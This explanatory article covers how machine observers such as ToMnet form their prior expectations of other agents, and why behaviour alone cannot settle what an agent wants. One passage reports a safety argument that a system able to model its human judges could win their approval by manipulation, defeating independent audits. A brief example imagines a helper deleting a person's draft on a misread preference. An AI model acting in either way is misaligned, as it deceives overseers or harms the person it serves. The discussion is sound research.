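# How learned models of other agents acquire their initial structure

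## What a model of another agent is

An agent model is whatever inside a system lets it predict what another agent will do, believe or want. People have such models of one another. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others, and to predict behaviour from them, *theory of mind*, a term David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced in a 1978 paper on chimpanzees. Machine learning systems can acquire agent models by training on the behaviour of simulated agents, records of human choices or human-written text. Before such a system has observed a particular agent do anything, it already expects some actions more than others. Researchers have used mathematical theory, experiments on small networks and examinations of large language models to investigate where these first expectations come from.

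The standard illustration is a story from child psychology. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Where will Sally look for it when she comes back? According to *Pretending and believing* (Leslie, 1994), by about age four children answer that she will look in the basket. Psychologists call this a false-belief test, in which the subject must predict where a character will search for an object that was moved while the character was not watching.

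The story does not contain the answer, obvious as it seems. An observer (the system that does the modelling, whether a child or a network) has to assume that Sally still wants the marble, that her beliefs come from what she has seen, that they stay the same while the world changes out of her sight, and that she will walk to where she thinks the marble is. None of this is visible. Leslie asked how a preschool child can learn about mental states at all when nobody can see, hear or feel them. A network that learns from behaviour has the same problem, since its data include Sally's steps but not her beliefs.

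An observer can also arrive at "basket" by simpler rules, such as always naming the first location in the story. Experimenters therefore add a true-belief control, the same story except that Sally watches the move, so the correct answer becomes the box. The first-location rule fails this control. A better rule, that characters search where they last saw the object, passes both versions and partly captures the notion of belief, but it fails if somebody tells Sally about the move by phone.

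### General expectations and knowledge of one agent

The prior is what an observer expects of an agent before seeing that agent act. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz et al., 2018), which introduced an observer network called ToMnet, distinguishes two kinds of knowledge in such a system. The *general* theory of mind is stored in the network's learned weights and covers what the agents in its training set have in common. The *agent-specific* theory of mind is a list of numbers that the network computes after watching one agent, and it covers what sets that agent apart. In Bayesian terms, the two correspond to a prior and a posterior.

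A small calculation shows the division of labour. Write *c* for an agent's character, *D* for what the observer has seen that agent do, *s* for the present situation and *a* for the next action. Then

A model of another agent gives the probability that the agent will take action a in state s, given observations D of its past behavior. It computes this probability by averaging over the characters c that the agent might have, so P(a | s, D) = Σ_c P(a | s, c) · P(c | D). Each character's weight, P(c | D), is proportional to P(D | c) · P(c), where P(D | c) is the probability that an agent with that character would produce the observed behavior and P(c) is the probability assigned to the character before any observations.

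Suppose the observer expects nine agents in ten to search where they last saw an object, and the tenth to pick one of the two places at random. If the observer has no history for Sally, the probability that she searches the basket is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If the observer once saw Sally search the wrong place for something that nobody had moved, she can only be the random kind of agent, and the probability drops to 0.5. The Sally-Anne story supplies no history, so the answer depends entirely on two general expectations that the observer must already have: what sorts of agent there are, P(c), and how an agent of each sort turns a situation into an action, P(a | s, c).

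### Where the initial structure can come from

One possible source of a model's initial structure is the network's architecture, the layout of modules, memory and connections that its designers fix before training. ToMnet has one module for an agent's past episodes and another for the current one. The first module processes each past episode separately and adds up the results, so the order of the episodes cannot affect the total. This amounts to assuming that an agent's character does not change over time.

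Designers can also write an assumption about behaviour directly into a system. The most common assumption is that people are roughly rational. Ho and Griffiths (2021) describe a version of it in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, in which a person picks a gamble with probability proportional to exp(Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ)), where the xᵢ are the possible outcomes, the pᵢ are their probabilities and u is a utility function that assigns each outcome a number. The person is more likely to pick a gamble with higher expected utility, but no choice is certain. Designers can run a model of this kind forwards to predict actions from goals and beliefs, or backwards to find the goals and beliefs that would have made the observed actions sensible, which is known as inverse planning.

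The remaining source is training data. Ho and Griffiths report that Peterson and colleagues trained a neural network on human decisions about more than 10,000 pairs of gambles without imposing any theory of choice. The network's predictions about a new person come almost entirely from those decisions.

These sources overlap. Every network, even one with no module for other agents, has an architecture that makes some functions easier to learn than others, but with random weights it predicts nothing useful about Sally. A prior can also be learned. ToMnet's prior comes from training on a population of agents, so data from earlier agents become the starting assumptions about the next one. Peterson and colleagues also built hybrids that keep the exponential formula above but use a neural network to learn the utility function u from the choices, so the model's form is built in and its content is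 learned. Whether an expectation was there "from the start" therefore depends on whether the start means before any training or before meeting this agent.

### The debate over children

Much of the vocabulary comes from an older argument in developmental psychology. In *Core systems in human cognition*, Kinzler and Spelke (2007) argue that human knowledge rests on at least four specialised systems, one of which represents animate agents. They draw on research on infants, adult nonhuman primates and people in diverse cultures. In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke discusses people as agents with causal powers separately from people as social beings with experiences to share, then discusses how infants' conceptions of people change as they learn language.

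Leslie proposed a specific innate mechanism that represents behaviour as a relation among four things. When a mother talks into a banana, her two-year-old registers an agent (mother), an attitude (pretends), a real object (this banana) and a description (it is a telephone). The same structure can represent Sally's belief if "believes" replaces "pretends". Leslie argued that the mechanism is innate partly because an imaginary telephone appears to cause real behaviour, and it is hard to see how a child could learn about the causal powers of imaginary things just by watching events.

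The rival tradition, theory-theory, holds that children construct their understanding of minds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts* traces the name to Adam Morton, who proposed in 1980 that everyday psychology is a kind of theory with which people explain and predict behaviour. Gopnik and Wellman (2012), in *Reconstructing constructivism*, formalised the idea with causal models and Bayesian learning. On their account, a child can learn the abstract framework as well as the particular hypotheses inside it, so much less would need to be innate. In simulation theory, the observer does much less theorising and instead imagines being in the other's place, using its own decision-making to work out what it would do. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, turns this into a design principle for machines, which should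 start from their own thinking process when they have no evidence about an agent. Assuming that another agent thinks as you do is reasonable between two people, but much less so between a person and a program.

Evidence from children has not settled the matter. Langley and colleagues (2022), in *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, cite a large study of five-year-old twins that attributed differences in theory-of-mind ability more to environment than to genes, and a smaller study of three-year-olds that found some genetic influence. Children whose parents often talk about mental states also develop the ability earlier. But these findings concern differences between children, so they would not reveal a mechanism that all children share.

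In machines, core knowledge resembles an architecture or a built-in prior, and theory-building resembles learning from data. Simulation has no equally clear counterpart, because it requires an observer that also chooses its own actions and can reuse that decision-making process to model others. ToMnet only observes and predicts, so it has no such process to reuse.

### Three ways of testing for an agent model

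The most direct test is to compare an observer's predictions with what agents do. This shows how accurate the predictions are on the cases tested, and well-chosen cases can rule out simple rules one at a time, as the true-belief control does. It cannot establish how the observer arrives at its answers. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, distinguish the claim that a system gives the same answers as humans from the claim that it computes them in the same way, which people often treat as one. They use the mirror test as a comparison. In that test, an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead passes by touching its own forehead and not the reflection. An engineer could program a robot to pass by raising its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view, without the robot recognising anything.

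Failure on the Sally-Anne task is also ambiguous, because a child may fail just because the story is hard to follow. A control task can check for this. According to The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind*, Debbie Zaitchik introduced a suitable one in 1990. Sally takes a Polaroid photograph of the ball in its first location, Anne moves the ball, and the child must say where the ball will be in the picture. The task is about as difficult as the original, but the outdated information is in a photograph instead of a person's mind. A child who fails both tasks may simply have trouble with this kind of story.

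A linear probe tests what information a network's activations carry. Activations are the numbers each layer produces as the network processes a story. The experimenter records them for many stories, labels each story by, say, whether Sally's belief is true or false, and fits a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. If the classifier then works on stories it was not fitted to, the activations carry information that separates the two cases in an easily readable form. But the probe may be detecting something other than belief, such as the phrase "left the room" if it appears in every false-belief story in the set. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information, since activations contain a great deal that never affects the output.

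Causal interventions test whether the network uses the information in its activations, by changing the activations and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. In patching, one runs the network on the false-belief story and on a matching true-belief story, copies activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the predicted search location flips from basket to box. In steering, one adds a chosen pattern of numbers to the activations, often a direction that a probe has found. If the answer changes, that part of the network influences the prediction. This does not by itself show that the part represents belief, because altering the trace of "left the room" could flip the answer too. A large enough change can also put the network in a state that no real story would produce, where its behaviour means little. The most convincing intervention would change where the network predicts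 Sally will look, leave its answer about where the marble really is unchanged, and have the same effect in stories with different wording.

A network can predict an agent's behavior accurately without explicitly representing the agent's beliefs. It may map events directly to Sally's next step, with whatever it has learned about her belief spread across the computation and not separately readable. A network may also hold a readable representation of her belief but not use it when predicting. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore ran separate experiments, first testing whether ToMnet's predictions accounted for false beliefs and then training it to report the beliefs themselves.

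### Why the source matters

The origin of an agent model largely determines where it will fail on unfamiliar people. Ho and Griffiths point out that the assumption of rationality can be applied to any situation but is false, as psychologists led by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began to document in the 1970s. Its errors are systematic. For example, an observer that assumes people are competent will tend to conclude that someone who forgot an appointment did not want to go. A model learned from data has no such fixed bias, but Ho and Griffiths warn that systems trained in one domain can struggle in a neighbouring one, and the same difficulty arises with people who differ from those in the data. An architecture that adds up past episodes will misjudge a person who has changed.

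Some safety researchers have questioned whether powerful systems should have models of people at all. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagine a system that designs a city's transport network. Human judges inspect the design and like it. Their approval is good evidence that the design is sound if the system has no model of humans. If it has one, the judges may like the design because the system predicted what they would approve of, and they cannot easily tell, because they are using their own judgement to evaluate it. Kumar and Garrabrant call this a loss of independent audits. They add that bugs are more dangerous in a system that holds detailed information about people, since a good psychological model is most of what manipulation requires. They also raise the possibility that a sufficiently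 rich model of a human could itself suffer.

They did not present the case for systems without models of humans as decisive. They acknowledged that it is unclear how to get useful work from a system that knows nothing of what people want, and that even abstract puzzles reveal information about whoever set them. Other researchers argued more strongly that picking out the behaviour people want from all possible behaviours takes a great deal of information about people. A system without it would be far less useful, and few developers would accept the loss while competitors did not. Human supervision of a system's reasoning also gives it information about humans, so avoiding that information means giving up a safeguard. A further objection was that the ability to model something is not close to the ability to abuse it. For example, a statistical model that predicts which crimes the police will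 solve is no closer to committing one. That is a fair answer to the worry about manipulation in simple systems, but it does not address the argument about audits, which requires only that a system can predict its judges' approval and is under pressure to win it.

Kumar and Garrabrant saw the choice of training data as one way to influence whether a system develops human models. They suggested that a system trained in a procedurally generated virtual world is much less likely to develop them than one trained on human text and video. Developers of large language models used human text, so any human models those systems contain are largely a by-product of learning to predict it.

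## Why behaviour alone does not determine an agent model

An observer who watched Sally for longer would see more of her actions, but still could not separate what she wants from what she believes or from how she acts on both. Researchers have studied this problem most precisely in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen. An algorithm then searches for the *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in every situation, that collects the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and looks for the reward function behind it, so it is a kind of inverse planning. It cannot start without a behavioural model, an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. According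 to Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, most algorithms assume one of three. The agent may always take a best action (optimality), it may trade reward against keeping its choices random (maximal causal entropy), or it may be Boltzmann-rational, which means that

P(a) ∝ exp(β Q(a)).

Here Q(a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a and then acts optimally, and β measures how strongly value affects choice. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random. At a large positive β it nearly always takes the best action, and at a negative β it favours worse actions.

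Suppose someone picks option A over option B 70% of the time. By the formula, the ratio of the two probabilities is exp(β[Q(A) − Q(B)]), so β[Q(A) − Q(B)] = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The choices determine this product but not its two factors. If β is 1, the person values A 0.85 more than B. If β is 0.1, they value A 8.5 more but choose carelessly. If β is −1, they value B 0.85 more and tend to pick the option they like less.

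Another thousand choices between A and B would give a more precise estimate of the 0.85 but no other information. Adding an option C helps a little. If she also picks B over C 70% of the time, the gap between B and C must equal the gap between A and B, but the size and direction of both gaps remain unknown. Most people would dismiss the negative β at once because they assume that people usually choose what they like, which the choices cannot show.

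### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the difficulty is general. They assumed that the observer knows a person's policy π completely, including what she would do in situations that never arise. They described the person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R represents what she wants. The *planner* p maps any reward function to a policy, and represents all her rationality, irrationality and bias. The pair fits the person if p(R) = π, and the observer has to find p and R from π.

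Every reward function fits. For any R at all, there is a planner that ignores what it receives and returns π. Some of the pairs that fit are also very simple:

- The person wants nothing, and her planner returns π whatever the reward.
- Her reward is 1 for whatever π makes her do and 0 for anything else, and her planner takes the action with the most immediate reward.
- Her reward is −1 for whatever π makes her do and 0 for anything else, and her planner takes the action with the least immediate reward.

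In Sally's case, these mean that she goes to the basket out of pure habit, that she goes because she enjoys opening it at such a moment, or that she hates opening it and always does what she hates most. None of these explanations involves the marble. Reversing the sign of both parts of the true pair gives another pair that fits her behaviour, in which Sally wants to avoid the marble but plans so badly that she goes where she thinks it is.

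Researchers have known since the first papers on inverse reinforcement learning that even a perfectly rational agent's behaviour is compatible with many reward functions. Much of that ambiguity is mild. Doubling every reward does not change which actions are best, and observing a rational agent in enough different environments removes most of the remaining ambiguity. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that more environments need not help when the agent's rationality is unknown, because the agent's policy already specifies what it does in every situation.

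The paper's example is a hand of poker. Counting the cards on the table, Alice has three kings and two tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is improbable, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice pays to see his cards. She may want the money and have worked out from the odds that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he will. The same move is consistent with two opposite reward functions. An observer could watch Alice play a hand in which she already knows Bob's cards, but would still be assuming something about how she reasons.

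Because of this ambiguity, a system that is supposed to help the person may serve them badly. Regret is the difference between the reward a policy earns and the most any policy could earn. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the helper does, some reward function gives it at least half the largest regret any policy could have. The helper cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the person's behaviour.

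### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this would work for choosing an agent model from behaviour. They measured an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

Suppose (p, R) is the fitting pair with the shortest program. A short addition that applies p to R turns that program into one for π. Another short addition wraps π in a degenerate pair, for instance one with a reward of zero and a planner that always returns π. The degenerate pair's program is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any fitting pair. The sign-reversed pair requires an even shorter addition, just two minus signs. These results are proved for programming languages that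 can express such operations briefly.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a pair most people would find reasonable is much longer than the degenerate ones. The reasonable pair would have to state the size of every bias. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed what people would pay for goods, with a larger effect for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner has to contain such details and classify them as errors. People also disagree about what counts as an error, both between and within cultures, and sometimes change their minds when somebody argues with them. Their judgments are therefore information that π does not supply. This argument is plausible, but even if the reasonable pair were as short as any other, its sign-reversed counterpart would be about as short, and a preference for short programs could not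 choose between them.

Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that degenerate pairs of planner and reward remain close to the minimum complexity even when the measure counts a program's running time as well as its length. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, makes the problem worse, because each degenerate pair has one part that is almost empty.

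They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that behaviour alone cannot supply these. People often agree about what somebody wants and where she went wrong, so they must share such assumptions. This gives some support to the nativist side of the debate over children. But the assumption from outside the data could be modest, for example that other people are roughly like oneself. A child has some access to her own wants, and simulation theory describes how she could use this to interpret other people.

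### When prediction can do without the split

An observer that only has to predict does not need to know which pair is right. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, it already knows π, so it can predict everything the person will do, and every pair that fits gives the same predictions. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, one of the two researchers compares the pairs to rival scientific theories that make identical predictions. No observation will ever change the theories' relative probability, and either works for prediction.

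This reply works for familiar situations. A network that has seen thousands of people choose between A and B can learn that 70% choose A without representing a preference. But real observers see only a small part of π and have to fill in the rest, so the pairs are no longer interchangeable. Suppose A was always on the left and is then moved to the right. An observer that attributes the earlier choices to a liking for A expects the person to choose A, while one that attributes them to a habit of reaching left expects her to choose B. Both explanations fit the old data perfectly. A new observation would distinguish them, but until then the prediction depends on the observer's prior.

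The split also matters when the observer acts on the person's behalf. A helper that gives her more of what she picks will do well if one reading of the 70% is correct and badly if the reverse is correct, even though both readings predict her choices equally well.

### Learning biases instead of assuming them

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) investigates how weak the assumptions needed to interpret behaviour can be. It gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A Boltzmann-rational model cannot distinguish between her underestimating the work and wanting to finish earlier, and her overestimating it and wanting to finish even later. Assuming a specific bias in advance can be worse. A model that attributes her behaviour to a weakness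 for short-term rewards might imply that she enjoys writing all night, and a system meant to help her might then delete the draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated twelve demonstrators moving around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. Six demonstrators chose their moves without random noise. One was optimal, one looked only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident that its moves would succeed, and one was underconfident. The last two overvalued nearby rewards. One of them failed to foresee that it would give in to temptation, and the other took a long detour to avoid the temptation. The other six demonstrators were the same agents with Boltzmann noise added. The observer used a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the steps of calculating each square's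 value. This let the researchers train the planner and the rewards by the same method.

Both learning methods assume that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. That assumption alone is not enough to escape the impossibility result. One method is also given the demonstrator's rewards in 7,000 tasks. It learns the planner from these tasks and then infers the rewards in another 1,000. The other method is given no rewards. It starts with a copy of an optimal agent as its planner, then adjusts the planner and the inferred rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations. The researchers scored each method by planning optimally for the inferred rewards and measuring how much of the maximum true reward this earned. They also tested how often each method predicted a demonstrator's move when the walls had changed.

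| Observer in the experiment by Shah and colleagues | Reward earned, average over 12 demonstrators | Reward earned, optimal demonstrator | Moves predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network planner, assumes optimality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network planner, assumes Boltzmann-rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learns planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
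| Starts from optimal planner, then learns planner and rewards | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learns planner and rewards with no starting assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Hand-written planner, no learning of biases | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

On average, both learning methods beat both standard assumptions. However, the network was only an approximate planner, which reduced the learning methods' scores. With the optimal demonstrator, a hand-written planner that matched it earned 98.1% of the maximum, about ten points more than either learning method. The same hand-written planner also did well with the other noise-free demonstrators, but earned only 8.7% when an otherwise optimal demonstrator made noisy choices. Shah and colleagues concluded that systems will need to get some knowledge of human biases from people and some from data.

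The right-hand column is the most relevant to agent models. The network with no starting assumption predicted moves better than any other method, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. The hand-written planner was the worst at predicting moves and the best at inferring rewards. The impossibility result explains why the best predictor learned almost nothing about the demonstrator's goals. The network found a combination of planner and reward that reproduced the behaviour, and nothing in its training favoured the right combination. Several moves are often equally good, which limits the accuracy any method can reach but does not explain the poor reward inference. These results come from small simulated worlds with no human demonstrators, so the percentages should not be taken as estimates for people.

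Another possible assumption is resource rationality, which Ho and Griffiths describe as maximising expected utility while accounting for the computation required and the limits of the mind. On this view many biases are sensible shortcuts, so an observer who knew a person's limits could infer a lot about her planner. Armstrong and Mindermann see the appeal but think the approach is extremely difficult to carry out. They also object that treating biases as shortcuts suited to our ancestors' environments wrongly assumes that people want roughly what evolution selected for.

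### Errors that do little harm

Any assumption about how preferences produce behaviour that is simple enough to use will be wrong about real people. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that human data differ detectably from data generated with the standard models, and that a complete account of this relationship would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. In practice, it is important to know which errors in the assumption would invalidate inferences from behaviour to preferences.

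An observer that assumes the wrong value of β will still rank all possible policies correctly, as long as the assumed and true values are both positive. If the person's β is 0.1 and the observer assumes 1, it will infer a gap of 0.85 where the true gap is 8.5, but it will shrink every other gap by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Skalse and Abate proved this for Boltzmann-rational agents in general, and also proved that no other error preserves the whole ranking. The scale does matter if a helper has to weigh the person's gain against somebody else's loss. An observer that gets the sign of β wrong will infer the opposite of what the person wants.

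An observer that needs only to find the best policy can tolerate a much larger mismatch between its assumptions and the person's behaviour. Suppose a person takes every action occasionally and, in every situation, takes the best action more often than any other. A Boltzmann-rational observer with unlimited data will then infer a reward function with the same best policies as her true one, even if her probabilities don't follow the exponential formula. People who are merely erratic satisfy this condition, but people with systematic biases often do not. For example, someone who always underestimates how long things take will usually start too late.

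An observer that assumes perfect optimality makes no allowance for mistakes. This agrees with the grid experiment, in which the network planner that assumed optimality earned 87.3% with an optimal demonstrator and 8.5% with a noisy one. Allowing for mistakes keeps the observer from treating every mistake as a preference. It also lets the observer learn from mistakes, because how often someone takes the second-best option shows how close it is to the best.

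Even a systematic bias can be informative if the observer knows about it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a person near a hole with a reward on either side. A rational person walks away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so an observer learns nothing about them from her behaviour. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

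### Errors that can ruin the inference

A small mistake about how much a person discounts the future can do much more damage than a large mistake about β. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that the observer must have exactly the right discount rate to be sure of finding the best policy. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they showed that a nearly correct rate does not guarantee even a nearly correct reward function, contrary to what they had supposed in 2022. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. However small the mistake in the discount rate, they could not guarantee a distance below 0.5.

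For example, suppose γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is added to the reward for every move from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount rate (a reward one step later counts for γ times as much) and Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each state. Along any route, the amount added for entering a state exactly cancels the amount subtracted for leaving it one step later. Only a constant for the starting state remains, and the agent's choices don't affect it. Behaviour therefore cannot show whether the reward function contains such a term.

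Suppose the person's true rate is 0.90 and the observer assumes 0.91. Let Φ be 1,000 for the kitchen and 0 everywhere else. The added terms cancel at 0.91, so the observer has no evidence against them. At the true rate, they leave 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units of reward for each step that ends in the kitchen. If the person's real rewards are around 1, this spurious reward is about ten times larger.

An observer has the same kind of trouble if its beliefs about how the world responds to actions are slightly wrong. Choices depend on the average reward an action brings, so the observer can move reward from one possible outcome to another without contradicting the behaviour, as long as the average stays the same. If it has the probabilities of the outcomes wrong, a change that keeps the average the same by its own calculation will alter the true average. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues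 which found that a mistake about which options a person thought she had can also be catastrophic. An observer that does not know that Sally missed the move would make this kind of mistake when interpreting her search.

Small errors in measuring behaviour can also matter. If someone picks A 50.1% of the time, an error of 0.2 percentage points reverses the inferred preference. If she hardly cares which option she gets, the mistake does her little harm, although it counts as a complete reversal on Skalse and Abate's scale. But she may care a great deal and still choose almost at random because her β is very low, in which case the mistake could do her serious harm.

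### How likely the bad cases are

These results concern what an observer can guarantee, and a worst case may be rare. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) showed that, for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they could construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. They argued that this worst case is unlikely. The construction is artificial, because it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data.

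Hong and colleagues then proved a more hopeful result. Let θ be the unknown numbers in the reward function. If the probability of the observed actions is strongly log-concave in θ, the expected squared error in θ is at most a constant times the divergence between the person's policy and the assumed one. Roughly, this condition requires that making chocolate more rewarding never leads someone who already prefers chocolate to switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues show that even a simple navigation problem can violate it.

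For a wrong discount rate, they also proved a bound on the divergence between the policies that shrinks in proportion to the error. The bound is loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and rates of 0.90 and 0.91, it permits a divergence of about 11, while no policy over five actions can diverge from uniformly random choice by more than 1.6. It still guarantees that the divergence vanishes as the assumed rate approaches the true one.

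Hong and colleagues' experiments agreed with the hopeful result. In grid worlds where a demonstrator underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about the future, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They then collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate these players. As they gradually changed the assumed model from a near-optimal player to this imitation, the inferred reward improved.

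Skalse and Abate object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. Two reward functions can be numerically close but rank all policies in opposite orders, as a tiny reward and its negative do. Reward functions that are far apart can also produce identical rankings. Skalse and Abate also object to the assumption, which rarely holds in practice, that a single reward function fits the data best.

The experiments also assume that the observer already knows the form of the reward and has to infer only one number, either the value of the goal in the grids or the position of the landing pad in the game. This assumption may explain most of the disagreement. In the game, the observer already knew that the pilot wanted to land, so it could not have inferred a different kind of goal. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results,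 provided the true one remains among them. The researchers could be sure of that for the lunar lander because they had designed the game, but for a person going about her day, somebody has to decide which goals are possible before the observer sees her do anything.

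## Observer networks trained on populations of agents

The training population can determine which goals count as possible. Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind and Google Brain built ToMnet to be an observer that needed no handwritten assumption such as Boltzmann-rationality. They generated populations of simulated agents, trained a network to predict them, and described the resulting agent models as learned "from scratch". Because they knew how they had generated each population, they could compare the network's learned predictions with the correct answer, which nobody can do with a network trained on human behaviour.

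The agents act in mazes of 11 by 11 squares that contain walls and four coloured objects. At each step an agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. During training, ToMnet receives some past episodes of one agent and a situation from a new maze, predicts what that agent will do there, and then repeats the task with another agent. The agents carry no labels, so the network can infer what sort of agent it is observing only from the past episodes. This is meta-learning, in which a network trains over many agents so that it can adapt to a new one from few observations.

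### What the architecture supplies

The *character net* turns an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers, the character embedding. The *mental state net* takes this embedding and the current episode up to the present step, and produces a second set of numbers. The *prediction net* combines both sets of numbers with the current layout of the maze. It outputs a probability for each possible next action, a probability that the agent will consume each object by walking onto it, and a map of the squares where the agent will probably spend its time.

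Despite its name, nothing in the mental state net refers to beliefs or desires. Training adjusts all three modules together to improve the predictions, and each module learns to compute whatever helps. But the architecture does separate an agent's lasting traits from its temporary state. ToMnet also doesn't have to learn which thing in the scene is the agent, because it receives each maze as a stack of grids, with one for the walls, one for each object and one for the agent.

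A similar architecture can learn to predict things that have no mind. Mahdavian and Diehl Martinez (2018), in *Theory of Machine Networks*, trained a simplified ToMnet on 42 simulated cars. The network predicted a car's next movement from the car's recent throttle, braking, steering and movement. Its mean squared error was 0.004 on the training cars and 0.008 on 12 new ones, for movements of up to about 60. Its embeddings grouped sport utility vehicles together, probably because they are heavy. The low error may be less impressive than it looks, because the researchers sampled the cars ten times a second and did not compare the network with a rule that predicts each movement will repeat the last. Still, the network evidently represents a car's mass much as ToMnet represents an agent's character.

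### A prior learned from random agents

The simplest agents ignore the maze and choose among five actions with fixed probabilities. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew each agent's probabilities from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α determines how even the probabilities tend to be. At α = 0.01, almost every agent has one action that it nearly always takes. At α = 3, most agents mix their actions. The researchers called the agents generated with one value of α a *species*, sampled 1,000 agents from each species and trained a separate ToMnet with the same architecture on each sample. Each ToMnet received up to ten single moves by an agent and predicted the agent's first move in a new maze.

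The best possible prediction follows from Bayes' rule. If an agent has made the same move on all *n* occasions that the observer has seen, the probability that it will make that move again is

(α + n) / (5α + n).

The parameter α acts like a number of imaginary earlier sightings of each action. With no real sightings, each action has a probability of 1/5 for both species. After one sighting of an action, its probability is 1.01/1.05, or 0.96, for α = 0.01, and 4/16, or 0.25, for α = 3. After five sightings of the same action, the values are 0.99 and 0.40. ToMnet's predictions were close to these. Two observers with the same architecture can therefore draw very different conclusions from the same single move because they were trained on different populations.

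Rabinowitz and colleagues found that observers made worse predictions about species they had not trained on. The formula shows how much worse these predictions can be. Suppose an observer trained at α = 0.01 sees an agent of the α = 3 species move left once. It gives the other four actions a combined probability of less than 4%, but the agent will take one of them next about 75% of the time. In the reverse case, an observer trained at α = 3 gives a probability of 25% to an α = 0.01 agent repeating its first action, which happens 96% of the time. On a logarithmic score, the first observer does much worse than one that gives every action 20%, while the second does slightly better than that baseline.

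An observer trained on both species together learned to infer which species an agent belonged to. If the two species are equally common, the first move gives no information about the species, and the best estimate of the probability that the agent will repeat it is the average of the two species' values, about 0.61. If the second move is the same, the probability that the agent belongs to the predictable species rises to 79%. If the second move is different, the agent is 95% likely to belong to the erratic species. ToMnet's predictions approximated this two-level inference too.

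Rabinowitz and colleagues were not surprised by these results, because earlier work had shown that networks trained this way should approximate Bayesian inference. They also got similar results with a wide range of architectures for the character net. At least for random agents, the prior came almost entirely from the training population.

### Agents with goals

In the next experiment, each agent strongly preferred one of the four objects and planned the best route to it. Moving cost 0.01 per step, and consuming any object ended the episode. Before it had any data on a particular agent, ToMnet had already learned to predict that the agent would move out of corners and would consume an object if it was the only one within reach. Given a few moves from the agent's past episodes, it also predicted which object the agent would go for.

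The researchers then raised the penalty for each step to 0.5 for a fifth of the agents. An ordinary agent whose favourite object was worth almost 1 would walk nearly a hundred extra steps to get it, if the maze allowed, while an agent with the higher penalty would walk fewer than two. ToMnet could often distinguish the two kinds from a single past episode. If the agent had passed nearby objects to reach a distant one, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the same object from anywhere in a new maze. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would do so again. Taking the nearest object was ambiguous, since that object might also have been the agent's favourite, so the best prediction depends on how common each kind of agent is.

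When the researchers limited ToMnet's character embedding to two numbers, agents with the same favourite object ended up close together, even though ToMnet does not have to infer a reward function. This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, because every agent in the population planned optimally, so they differed mostly in reward. An agent that hated the pink object and always did what it hated most would have had the same embedding as one that loved it.

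### Predicting trained networks

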